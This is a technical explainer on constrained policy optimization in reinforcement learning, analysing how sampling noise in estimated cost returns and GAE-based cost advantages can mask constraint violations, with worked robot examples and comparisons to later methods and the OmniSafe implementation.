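# Sampling noise in cost estimates and its effect on trust-region constrained policy updates

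## How constrained policy optimization turns a batch of data into an update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for settings where trial and error is dangerous, such as a factory where a robot arm learning to assemble a new product could damage the plant or hurt people nearby. CPO improves the agent's behavior in small steps, and Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit after each step. The proof assumes exact averages over everything that could happen to the agent, but the algorithm has only a finite batch of experience, so the numbers it uses to choose a step all contain some random error.

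### Costs, limits and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and it repeats this many thousands of times. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. In constrained policy optimization (CPO), the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ.

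A Markov decision process describes such a task mathematically. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which assigns a cost to each step just as the reward function assigns a reward, and a cost limit d. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, but Achiam and colleagues used only one in their experiments, and one is enough to follow the method. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describes it as the prevalent one in the field.

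The cost return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of costs:

    J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

Here C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and the expectation E is over the trajectories (complete runs of states and actions) that the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later costs less weight. Achiam and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a cost 200 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. A policy satisfies the constraint when J_C(π) ≤ d.

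Suppose a delivery robot shares a sidewalk with pedestrians. It earns reward for delivering parcels and incurs a cost of 1 for each second it spends within half a meter of a person. If its owner sets the limit d at 10, then, ignoring discounting, the robot may spend an average of 10 seconds per trip that close to people. A policy that does so for 5 seconds on half of its trips and 15 seconds on the other half meets the limit exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish such limits from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a drone's altitude corridor or a robot joint's torque limit. CPO handles limits on averages, so it has to estimate the average cost from many trips.

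When a task is small and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy that satisfies the cost limit. This method can't be used for a task like the simulated humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments, where the state consists of 102 continuous numbers. CPO instead searches locally. It starts from some policy, looks for a better one close by, moves to it and repeats.

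### Forecasting the cost of a policy that has not yet run

Before each update, the algorithm has to estimate a candidate policy's cost from data collected with the current policy, to check whether the candidate would respect the limit. It can't run every candidate to measure its cost because there are far too many, and running one could produce the behavior that the limit is meant to prevent.

The forecast uses the cost advantage, A_C(s, a): how much more future cost action a brings in state s than the policy's average action in that state. If the delivery robot at some corner can expect 4 more seconds of close contact on average, and 7 if it turns toward a crowded doorway, then turning toward the doorway has a cost advantage of 3. The reward advantage A(s, a) has the same definition with reward in place of cost. An identity due to Sham Kakade and John Langford links advantages to whole policies.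 For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

    J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ],   states and actions from π′

The advantages on the right are those of the current policy, so they can be estimated from the batch, but the states and actions come from the new policy, for which there is no data yet.

The algorithm can compute the probability of any action under both the current policy π and the new policy π′, so it weights each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It cannot reweight states this way, because how often the new policy would visit a state depends on the environment's dynamics, which the algorithm does not know. CPO therefore uses the states the current policy visited as if the new policy had visited them.

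This works for small changes because the error from using the old states is a product of two small numbers, as the proof in Achiam and colleagues' appendix shows. The error is, up to the factor 1/(1 − γ), the change in how often the agent visits each state multiplied by the new policy's expected advantage there, summed over states. The current policy's expected advantage is zero in every state by definition, so a slightly different policy has an expected advantage close to zero. It also visits each state with only slightly different frequency. Halving the policy change therefore roughly halves the forecast change in cost but cuts the error to about a quarter.

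How small the policy change must be depends on the discount factor, γ. Achiam and colleagues proved that the state frequencies shift by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities. At γ = 0.995, that multiplier is 398. Each step must be kept short because, in the worst case, a modest change in behavior early in a trajectory can lead the agent to entirely different states.

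### The ideal update

CPO measures the length of a step by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. In a single state s, the KL divergence of the new policy π′ from the current policy π is the sum, over actions a, of π′(a|s) × log[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)]. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states the current policy visits, is at most a radius δ. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01, which is about the KL divergence produced by changing a coin's chance of heads from 50 to 57 percent.

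With π_k for the policy at iteration k, the ideal CPO update picks the next policy by solving this problem:

    maximize     E[ A(s, a) ]
    subject to   J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d
                 average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ

In both expectations, the states come from π_k and the actions come from the candidate policy. The middle line states that the forecast from the previous paragraphs must not exceed the limit. If the delivery robot's current policy has a cost return of 9 and the limit is 10, the candidate's forecast cost return can be at most 1 higher than the current policy's.

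Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter problem, in which both the objective and the constraint carry an extra penalty that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy's cost is within the limit d, this version keeps every later policy within it too. But the penalty becomes very steep for discount factors near 1, and the steps it allows may be too short to be useful. CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region of fixed radius δ, which means the cost may exceed d by a bounded amount.

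### The version a computer can solve

Solving the ideal problem directly for a network with thousands of parameters takes too much computation. For small δ it is close to a much simpler problem. Write x for the change in parameters, θ − θ_k. The practical update is

    maximize     gᵀx
    subject to   c + bᵀx ≤ 0
                 ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vector g is the gradient of the expected reward advantage, and gᵀx is a linear estimate of how much a step x improves the reward. Similarly, b is the gradient of the cost return, and bᵀx estimates how much the step changes it. The cost gap c is J_C(π_k) − d, which is positive when the current policy violates the constraint. H is the Fisher matrix, and ½xᵀHx approximates the KL divergence between the current and updated policies. This approximation is quadratic because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so a linear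 model would predict zero divergence for every step.

When the problem has a solution, it has the form

    x = (1/λ) × H⁻¹(g − νb)

The multiplier ν weights cost against reward. At ν = 0 the step direction depends only on reward, and a larger ν turns the step further away from directions that increase cost. The multiplier λ scales the step to keep it inside the trust region. Achiam and colleagues give both multipliers in closed form for a single constraint. The formula depends only on the radius δ and four numbers: c, gᵀH⁻¹g, gᵀH⁻¹b and bᵀH⁻¹b.

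CPO computes ν from scratch at every update. Primal-dual methods, the main alternative, carry ν over from one update to the next and adjust it slightly according to the latest cost gap. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that ν then lags behind the violation, so the policy is unsafe while ν is too small and overcautious once ν has grown too large. CPO avoids this lag but loses the averaging that slow adjustment provides, so an unlucky batch affects ν immediately and at full strength.

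### One pass through the algorithm

The algorithm begins each iteration by running the current policy and recording a batch of trajectories. Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 or 100,000 time steps, but the number of trajectories per batch varied widely between tasks. In the task where a simulated humanoid runs in a circle, trajectories could last 1,000 steps, so a batch of 50,000 steps holds about 50 of them if none ends early. In a task where a point collects apples and avoids bombs, trajectories last 15 steps, so a batch of the same size holds more than 3,000. The humanoid's batch is therefore a small sample for estimating a cost return, which is an average over trajectories.

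The algorithm then estimates g, b, H and c. In OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation for a CPO implementation in a software library for safe reinforcement learning, c is the average cost of recorded episodes minus the limit. The gradients g and b require an advantage for every recorded action. Advantages can't be observed directly, so the algorithm trains a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from a state, and combines its predictions with the costs in the batch using generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula whose parameter λ (unrelated to the multiplier above) trades variance against bias. A second critic does the same for reward. The Fisher matrix H is an average over the states in the batch. Inverting it would take too much computation, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that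 uses H only to multiply vectors.

| Quantity | Source of the estimate | Errors in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap c | Average cost of recorded trajectories, minus d | Sampling error |
| Cost gradient b | Batch average that uses estimated cost advantages | Sampling error, critic bias |
| Reward gradient g | Batch average that uses estimated reward advantages | Sampling error, critic bias |
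| Fisher matrix H | Average over states in the batch | Sampling error |

The user sets d, δ and γ, so their values are known exactly, and the algorithm can compute the policy's own action probabilities exactly. Everything else in the practical problem is an estimate. The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies errors in the cost advantages. It equals 200 at γ = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 in a candidate's average cost advantage moves the forecast of its cost return by 2, which is a fifth of the allowance when the limit is 10.

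With the estimates in hand, the algorithm tests whether the practical problem has a solution, which comes down to comparing c with √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), the largest predicted cost change: the most that a step inside the trust region can change cost according to the linear model. If c is no larger, some step in the trust region meets the estimated constraint, and the algorithm takes the feasible step, the one that raises reward as far as the constraint and the radius allow. If c is larger, no permitted step brings the predicted cost down to the limit. The algorithm then takes a recovery step,

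    x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b

which ignores reward and goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the predicted cost most.

The update ends with backtracking. Because the linear and quadratic models may be inaccurate at the proposed parameters, the algorithm recomputes the forecasts there and shortens the step until they pass its checks. It uses the same batch for these checks as it used to choose the step. The algorithm then collects a new batch with the new policy and repeats the cycle.

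### Three kinds of error

Sampling error comes from the randomness in which batch was collected. If the delivery robot ran the same policy for a second week, it would meet different pedestrians, and the estimates of c, b, g and H would all differ somewhat. More data reduces this error, but slowly. For an average over independent trajectories, halving the typical error takes four times as many trajectories.

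Critic bias is systematic. If the cost critic underestimates the danger of doorways, it distorts the advantages of all actions near them in the same way, so averaging over a thousand visits reduces the noise but leaves the bias. A larger batch reduces the bias only to the extent that it trains a better critic. OmniSafe's code adds to the problem by updating the policy before the critics, so each policy update uses a critic trained on data from earlier policies.

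Model error would remain even with an infinite batch and a perfect critic. It comes from extrapolating reward and cost linearly, approximating the KL divergence quadratically, and using the current policy's states in place of the next policy's. Belouadah and colleagues bound the linear part: if the slope of the constraint changes at a rate of at most L, the linear prediction is off by at most L/2 times the squared length of the step. Backtracking detects some of the model error because it uses the candidate policy's actual action probabilities instead of a linear approximation, but it can't detect the error from the states because the batch contains only those the current policy visited.

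A smaller trust region protects against model error much better than against a wrong estimate of the policy's current cost. Step length is proportional to the square root of δ, so cutting δ to a quarter halves the step and the predicted change in cost. Model error falls to about a quarter, and the effect of an error in b halves. An error in c does not shrink at all. If the batch puts the robot's cost return at 9 when it is really 11, the policy is already over the limit, but the algorithm computes the update as if the policy were under it, however short the step is.

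### Later methods with the same structure

Several later algorithms compute the step differently from the same estimates. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes a trust-region step for reward alone, then projects the result onto the nearest point in the set of parameters that satisfy c + bᵀx ≤ 0. The same formula applies to policies inside and outside the limit, so PCPO has no separate recovery step. It also uses no line search. PCPO computes the same four quantities from a batch of trajectories, and an error in c or b misplaces the boundary onto which it projects.

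*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends CPO to teams of agents that update one after another. Each agent solves its own linear and quadratic problem, with a recovery step and backtracking as in CPO. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average cost per step, which removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the constraint. Its recovery step can also include a move toward lower reward, because the researchers reason that less reward tends to mean less cost in their environments. Pure cost reduction was still among the settings that performed best. They say that sampling error and the approximate handling of H can lead the algorithm to policies that violate the constraint.

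In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) build the cost limit into the trust region itself. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds to the KL divergence a term that grows as a candidate's predicted cost approaches the limit, so the region flattens against the boundary and steps tend to run alongside it. As the weight on that term goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's. Like CPO, C-TRPO samples a batch, switches to a recovery step when the policy leaves the safe set, and backtracks. They motivate the change by arguing that CPO's cost tends in practice to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantages and to a constraint that has no effect until the policy is already close to the boundary. The term they add also depends on estimated costs, and they report that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on how accurately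 it estimates the cost advantage and value functions.

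## Error in the estimated cost return

The cost gap c takes less computation than any other estimate in CPO's update. The algorithm adds up the discounted costs of each trajectory in the batch, averages these totals over the N trajectories and subtracts the limit:

    ĉ = (1/N) × [ C(τ₁) + C(τ₂) + … + C(τ_N) ] − d

Here C(τᵢ) is the discounted cost of trajectory i, and the hat marks an estimate. The formula uses no critic, so sampling is its only source of error. The average of ĉ over all the batches that the policy could have produced equals c, but the estimate from any single batch can be far from c.

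### Why trajectories count and time steps do not

Each trajectory supplies one random draw of C(τ). Let σ be the standard deviation of these draws. For independent trajectories, the variance of the sum is Nσ², so the variance of the average is σ²/N and the standard error is

    SE = σ / √N

The number of time steps does not appear. Longer trajectories can change σ, but they add no draws.

Steps within a trajectory can't replace separate trajectories because they depend on each other. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe region, in trajectories of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.995. If it has a 5 percent chance of being outside at each step, regardless of where it was before, its cost return is 9.9, σ is 2.2, and 50 trajectories give an SE of 0.31. If it instead spends one trajectory in 20 entirely outside the region and the rest entirely inside, the cost return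 is still 9.9, but σ is 43 and the SE is 6.1, about 20 times as large from the same number of steps. Real policies fall between these two cases, since a robot that leaves the region usually stays out for a while.

Discounting makes long trajectories even less useful. At γ = 0.995, the second half of a 1,000-step trajectory carries less than 8 percent of the total weight, so half of the steps in the batch have little influence on ĉ.

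### The chance of getting the sign wrong

A large error can give ĉ the wrong sign, so that a policy over the limit appears to be under it or the reverse. By the central limit theorem, ĉ is approximately normal for large N, with mean c and standard deviation SE. If c is positive, ĉ comes out negative only when the random error falls below −c, which is |c|/SE standard deviations below zero. The case of a negative c is the mirror image. In both cases

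    chance of the wrong sign = Φ(−|c| / SE)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Distance from the limit, in SEs | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

The delivery robot that spends 5 seconds near people on half of its trips and 15 on the other half has a σ of 5. If a policy update adds half a second to every trip, its cost return rises to 10.5 and c is 0.5. With 25 trips in the batch, the SE is 1 and the robot has a 31 percent chance of appearing to be within the limit. The chance falls to 16 percent with 100 trips and 2.3 percent with 400. The number of trips needed for a given chance is proportional to 1/c², so if c were 0.05, it would take 10,000 trips to bring the chance down to 16 percent.

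Small gaps are common in CPO. Achiam and colleagues report that it drove the cost almost to the limit in all their experiments, and a policy exactly at the limit is equally likely to appear on either side of it. A sign error at a tiny gap does little harm by itself, because any violation it hides is also tiny. The SE better indicates how large a violation can go unnoticed, since a policy has to exceed the limit by two SEs before about 98 percent of batches show the violation.

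### Batch sizes in the original experiments

The settings that Achiam and colleagues published give these batch sizes:

| Task | Time steps per batch | Steps per trajectory | Trajectories per batch | Limit d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 3,333 | 0.1 |
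| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.2 |

The fourth column is the second divided by the third, so it assumes full-length trajectories. In Ant-Gather, a trajectory ends early if the ant, a four-legged robot, falls over, so a batch can hold more than 200 trajectories.

Converting these counts into standard errors requires σ, which changes with the policy. In Humanoid-Circle, the standard error is 0.14σ. If σ were 10, equal to the cost limit, the standard error would be 1.4, and a policy with a true cost return of 11 would appear to satisfy the constraint in 24 percent of batches.

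In Ant-Gather, the cost is 1 for each bomb the robot collects. Suppose the number of bombs per trajectory follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events and has a variance equal to its mean. Ignoring discounting, a policy exactly at the limit collects an average of 0.2 bombs per trajectory, so σ is √0.2, or about 0.45, and the SE is 0.45/√200, or about 0.032, which is 16 percent of the limit. A policy 10 percent over the limit would appear to comply in about 27 percent of batches. If the robot collected bombs two at a time, with the same average per trajectory, the SE would rise to 22 percent of the limit.

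Under the same assumption, the error is much smaller in Point-Gather. Its batches have half as many time steps and its limit is half as high, but each batch contains over 3,000 trajectories. The SE is 5.5 percent of the limit, and a policy 10 percent over the limit would appear to comply in only 4 percent of batches.

In every task except Point-Gather, the constraint applied to a modified cost, which added a learned prediction of the robot's chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues note that this smooths out sparse costs, since near misses also add to the cost. In Ant-Gather they gave the prediction a weight of only 0.01, so bombs would still account for most of the cost if the predictions were accurate.

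### Why rare costs are the hardest to measure

Under the Poisson assumption, the SE as a fraction of the cost return is 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of costly events in the batch. At the Ant-Gather limit, a batch contains about 40 bombs, so the SE is about 16 percent of the cost return (1/√40). Reducing the error to 5 percent would take 400 bombs, or 2,000 trajectories, which is a million time steps at full length. If the limit were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a batch would contain about four bombs and the SE would be half the limit. People tend to set strict limits on serious events, so the most important constraints can have the noisiest estimates.

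Rare, high-cost events cause a further problem. Suppose the delivery robot usually keeps clear of people, but on 1.5 percent of trips it gets stuck in a crowd for 1,000 seconds. Its cost return is 15, well over the limit of 10. A batch of 50 trips has a 47 percent chance of containing no such trip, and the estimated cost return is then 0. If the batch contains one, the estimate is 20, so no batch can produce an estimate near 15. The normal approximation puts the chance of the wrong sign at 39 percent. This is too low because the central limit theorem doesn't work well with only 50 trips from such a lopsided distribution.

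Calculating the SE from the batch doesn't solve this. When all 50 trips have zero cost, their standard deviation is zero, so the calculated SE is also zero, even though this is the batch that underestimates the cost most.

### How the error grows for different constraints

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyze how rarity affects constraints on the probability of a high-cost trajectory. The constraint is P(C(τ) > ℓ) ≤ ε, where C(τ) is the cost of a single trajectory, ℓ is the limit on that cost, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Unlike a constraint on the average cost, this constraint distinguishes the robot that sometimes gets stuck for 1,000 seconds from one that spends 15 seconds near people on every trip.

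The error measure is relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For the cost gap c, this is SE²/c², where SE is the standard error of the estimated gap. When the SE is as large as the gap, the relative variance is 1 and the estimate has a 16 percent chance of having the wrong sign.

Their Proposition 5.5 compares three ways to impose the constraint, given N trajectories. An indicator constraint uses the fraction of trajectories that cost more than ℓ. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the highest-cost fraction ε of trajectories, and keeping it below ℓ also satisfies the original constraint. They propose bounding the probability of exceeding ℓ using the first two moments of the cost, which are the averages of C(τ) and C(τ)².

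| Constraint | Trajectories that contribute | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those that cost more than ℓ, a fraction p | of order 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The most expensive, a fraction ε | of order 1/(εN) |
| First two moments | Those with any cost at all, a fraction f | of order 1/(fN) |

"Of order" means that the relative variance lies between two fixed multiples of the expression. In each row, the denominator is the expected number of trajectories that contribute to the estimate. With N = 200 and ε = 0.02, CVaR depends on about four trajectories. For a policy that exceeds ℓ on 1 percent of trajectories, the indicator depends on about two. Its typical error is then 70 percent of the distance between p and ε. If every trajectory incurs some cost, the moments depend on all 200.

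The appendix covers CPO's own constraint, on the average cost, as well. In the notation used here, its exact relative variance is

    (J_C / c)² × (1/N) × (R/f − 1)

where R is the average squared cost among trajectories with a positive cost, divided by the square of their average cost. Under the Poisson assumption at the Ant-Gather limit, R/f − 1 equals 5, and √(5/200) gives the 16 percent calculated earlier. The first factor grows rapidly near the limit. It is 81 for a policy 10 percent below the limit and 9,801 for one that is 1 percent below, so the second policy would need about 120 times as many trajectories for the same relative accuracy.

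The proposition assumes independent trajectories, non-negative costs and plain averages with no critic. Both ℓ and the cost that marks the start of the most expensive fraction ε must be positive, and no more than a vanishing share of trajectories may cost exactly the latter amount. Three further assumptions restrict the policies to which it applies:

- Among the trajectories that contribute, the average squared contribution is at most a fixed multiple of the squared average. The same holds for their contributions to the gradient.
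- The terms for the two moments do not nearly cancel each other.
- The distance from the limit stays in proportion to the part of the constraint that comes from sampling, and costs vary somewhat between trajectories.

The last of these excludes policies very close to the limit, where CPO tends to end up. Every estimator's relative variance grows without bound there, because the true value in the denominator approaches zero.

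R can be large even when f, the fraction of trips with any cost, is high. If 99 percent of the robot's trips cost 1 and the rest cost 900, f is 1 but R is about 81. The average cost is then about as hard to estimate as if only one trip in 81 had any cost. A high f therefore makes the average easier to estimate only when costs are also fairly even across trajectories.

The moment-based constraint loses its advantage over CVaR when f is no larger than ε. Its unbiased estimator also requires the true average cost, which is unknown, so the practical version uses the batch average instead. This adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Tangri and Calliess show that the constraint estimate keeps the same rate to leading order. For the constraint's gradient, they prove only the upper bound, under one more assumption.

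One experiment tested this scaling on IcyLake, a four-by-four grid that an agent must cross to reach a goal, with a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Over 30 random seeds, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR constraints grew as ε approached zero, while the moment-based constraint's relative variance stayed flat. This was true of both the constraint values and their gradients, even though the gradients used critics, which the proposition leaves out. The experiment supports the predicted effect of ε in one small task, but it did not vary f, so it does not test what happens as costs become rare.

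### Discounting and averaging in public code

Software can depart from the published definition of c. For example, the CPO code in OmniSafe (2023) computes c from the logged costs of episodes, its term for trajectories, and each logged cost is an undiscounted sum over the episode.

A policy with a cost of 0.05 per step over 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 50 but a discounted total of 9.9. A user who applied the original paper's limit of 10 to the undiscounted total would impose a constraint about five times as strict. Choosing the limit for undiscounted totals avoids this and makes the estimate of c unbiased for the quantity the user cares about. The undiscounted estimate can also be less noisy relative to its size. If costs at different steps were independent, the discounted sum would be only as precise as a plain average of about 400 steps, while the undiscounted sum uses all 1,000.

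A mismatch remains if the cost advantages are discounted. Halving the cost per time step in this example lowers the undiscounted total by 25 but the discounted total by only 5, so the cost gradient would understate how much a policy update can change the undiscounted total. Tangri and Calliess avoid this in their experiments by using a cost discount factor of 1 throughout. OmniSafe's CPO code also averages the cost gradient over time steps without the factor 1/(1 − γ), while c remains a total for a whole episode. An error in c is therefore larger relative to the predicted effect of an update than in the published algorithm.

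OmniSafe logs an episode's cost only when the episode finishes. If 20 copies of the environment each run for 1,500 steps and episodes last 1,000, the batch yields 20 logged costs, and the last 500 steps from each copy contribute nothing to c. When episodes vary in length and cost builds up over time, the average can also be biased low, because long episodes are more likely to be unfinished when the batch ends.

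OpenAI released its implementations of constrained algorithms as Safety Starter Agents, and its *Safety Gym* plots their results as the average sum of costs per episode. The plotted quantity may differ from the one used in the update, so anyone comparing c across implementations has to check separately how each one discounts and averages costs.

The estimated cost return may also be an average that includes data from earlier policies. OmniSafe's logger lets a programmer give any logged quantity a window, which keeps the most recent values even if they come from earlier updates. Without a window, the logger clears the values after each epoch (one round of data collection and updating). OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms* describes the logged cost as the average for the epoch, which is accurate only if the cost has no window.

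Averaging over a window of recent episodes would reduce noise but add delay. Suppose the window holds 100 episodes, each batch contains 20, and σ is 10. The average then covers the current policy and the four before it, and the SE falls from 2.2 to 1. But the data are on average two updates old. If the cost return is rising by 1 per update, the estimate is too low by 2, and the combined typical error, √(1² + 2²), is again 2.2. The window reduces this error if cost changes more slowly than that, but increases it if cost changes faster, as it may early in training. An unlucky batch also affects five consecutive updates instead of one. If batches are larger than the window, there is no delay, but the average would discard half the episodes in a batch of 200, raising the SE by 41 percent.

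## Variance and bias in estimated cost advantages

The cost gap c shows whether the current policy exceeds the limit. CPO uses the cost advantages to identify which actions are responsible, and these are harder to estimate than c. In a task with continuous states, the batch almost never contains two visits to the same state, so CPO compares each action's outcome with the cost critic's prediction of the average outcome. The critic's errors then add to the sampling error.

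### Building the estimate

John Schulman and colleagues introduced generalized advantage estimation (GAE) in 2016. Write V(s) for the true expected future cost from state s under the current policy and V̂(s) for the critic's prediction of it. GAE starts from the one-step error:

    e_t = C_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

This is the cost of step t, plus the predicted cost from the next state, minus the cost that the critic predicted before the step. If the critic is exact, the average of e_t for a given state and action equals the cost advantage. GAE adds up the one-step errors from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step:

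    Â_t = e_t + (γλ)e_{t+1} + (γλ)²e_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only e_t remains, so the estimate uses one observed cost and relies on the critic for everything after it. At λ = 1 the critic's predictions for later states cancel, which leaves

    Â_t = C_t + γC_{t+1} + γ²C_{t+2} + … − V̂(s_t)

This is the observed cost of the rest of the trajectory minus the critic's prediction at the start of it.

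At the delivery robot's corner, turning toward the doorway has a cost advantage of 3. Suppose the trip has three steps after the robot decides to turn, with no discounting. The turn costs nothing, and passing the doorway costs 3. The robot then crosses a square, which costs 8 if the square is busy and 0 if it is empty, with equal probability. The true expected future costs are 4 at the corner, 7 at the doorway and 4 at the square. The critic correctly predicts 4 at the corner but predicts only 5 at the doorway and 3 at the square.

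The first one-step error is 0 + 5 − 4 = 1 and the second is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. The third is 8 − 3 = 5 if the square is busy and 0 − 3 = −3 if it is empty. At λ = 0.5, the estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75 if the square is busy.

| λ | Estimate, busy square | Estimate, empty square | Average estimate | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
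| 1 | 7 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

The true advantage is 3. At λ = 0, the estimate has no random error but is 2 too low because the critic underestimates the doorway. At λ = 1, it is right on average, but any single estimate is off by 4. For one trip, λ = 0.5 has the smallest typical error (root-mean-square error). Averaging over more trips changes the ranking because it reduces only the random error. With 10 or more trips, λ = 1 is the most accurate of the three, and with 100 trips its typical error is 0.4, compared with about 1.25 at λ = 0.5.

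### What λ controls over a long trajectory

Let w(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error in state s. Substituting it into the sum gives the bias of GAE, with each w averaged over the states that could follow:

    bias of Â_t = γ(1 − λ) × [ w(s_{t+1}) + γλ w(s_{t+2}) + … ] − w(s_t)

In the example at λ = 0.5, this is 0.5 × (−2 − 0.5) = −1.25, which matches the table. Raising λ shifts weight from the critic's prediction for the next state to its predictions for later states, and at λ = 1 all these weights are zero.

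The random error grows with λ because more one-step errors enter the sum. With an exact critic, the one-step errors at different steps are uncorrelated. If they also have equal variance and the trajectory is long, the spread of Â_t is 1/√(1 − γ²λ²) times the spread of a single one-step error. At CPO's discount factor of 0.995, this gives:

| λ | Spread relative to λ = 0 | Total weight on the critic's later predictions |
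|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The estimate depends heavily on the critic even at λ = 0.95. Observed costs count mainly for the next 20 steps or so, while the discount factor gives weight to costs for a few hundred, so the critic has to account for the rest. An unexpected cost 50 steps after an action adds 78 percent of its size to that action's estimated advantage when λ = 1, but only about 1 percent when λ = 0.92.

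### How advantage errors enter the cost gradient

For a batch of T steps, the estimated cost gradient is

    b̂ = 1/(1 − γ) × (1/T) × [ Â₁∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + Â_T∇log π(a_T|s_T) ]

Moving the policy's parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s. Each recorded action adds its direction to b̂, multiplied by the action's estimated cost advantage. If an estimate is too low, the algorithm underestimates how much cost rises when the policy takes that action more often.

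Some critic errors do not bias b̂. The average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is zero in every state, so adding the same amount to every action's advantage in a state does not change b̂ on average. The term −w(s_t) in the bias formula is such an amount. At λ = 1 it is the only term, so even an inaccurate critic cannot bias b̂. A critic that is too low by the same amount in every state also leaves b̂ unbiased, at any λ. Bias comes from critic errors that depend on the action the policy took.

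Suppose the robot turns toward the doorway half the time and otherwise takes a quiet street with an expected cost of 1, which the critic predicts correctly. The true difference in expected cost between the two actions is 6, but at λ = 0 the estimated difference is 5 − 1 = 4, so the corner contributes only two-thirds of what it should to the cost gradient. If errors like this are common, the linear model underestimates how much the cost rises when the policy moves toward the dangerous action.

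Random errors can leave every component of b̂ correct on average and still make the vector too long, because each component's variance adds to the vector's expected squared length. The policy network for CPO's simulated humanoid has about 9,000 parameters. If the true gradient had length 1 and each component had an independent random error of typical size 0.01, the estimated gradient would typically have length √(1 + 9,000 × 0.01²), or about 1.38, and point more than 40 degrees away from the true gradient. The same errors inflate s = bᵀH⁻¹b, which CPO uses to calculate the largest predicted cost change.

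A higher λ also makes the errors at neighboring steps more correlated. At λ = 1, one collision late in a trajectory raises the estimated cost advantage of almost every action before it, including actions that did not contribute to it. Averaging over steps then removes less noise than it would if the errors were independent.

### The choice of λ in CPO's experiments

Achiam and colleagues found that CPO worked best with different values of λ for rewards and costs. They used 0.95 for rewards in every task. For costs, they used 1 in the two point-robot tasks and 0.5 in the three tasks with an ant or a humanoid. In these higher-dimensional tasks, setting the cost λ to 1 caused the algorithm to substantially overestimate the magnitude of the cost gradient and then take unsafe steps. They compared 0.5, 0.92 and 1 before choosing 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

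An overestimated gradient can cause unsafe steps when the policy is already over the limit. Suppose the cost return is 12, the limit is 10, and b̂ points in the right direction but is twice as long as b. The algorithm looks for a step that lowers the predicted cost by 2, but that step lowers the actual cost by only about 1. When the policy is under the limit, the same error makes the algorithm too conservative, since it overestimates how much of the remaining allowance a step will use. The appendix does not describe which situation produced the unsafe steps.

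The similar results at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.92 fit the variance calculation, which gives spreads of 1.15 and 2.5 times that of a one-step error. Both are far below the factor of 10 for long trajectories at λ = 1. Trajectory length may also explain why λ made no difference for the point robots. Their trajectories are so short that the spread at λ = 1 is at most about 7 times that of a one-step error, while the ant and humanoid trajectories are long enough for the full factor of 10. But the ant and humanoid tasks also involve larger networks and fewer trajectories per batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

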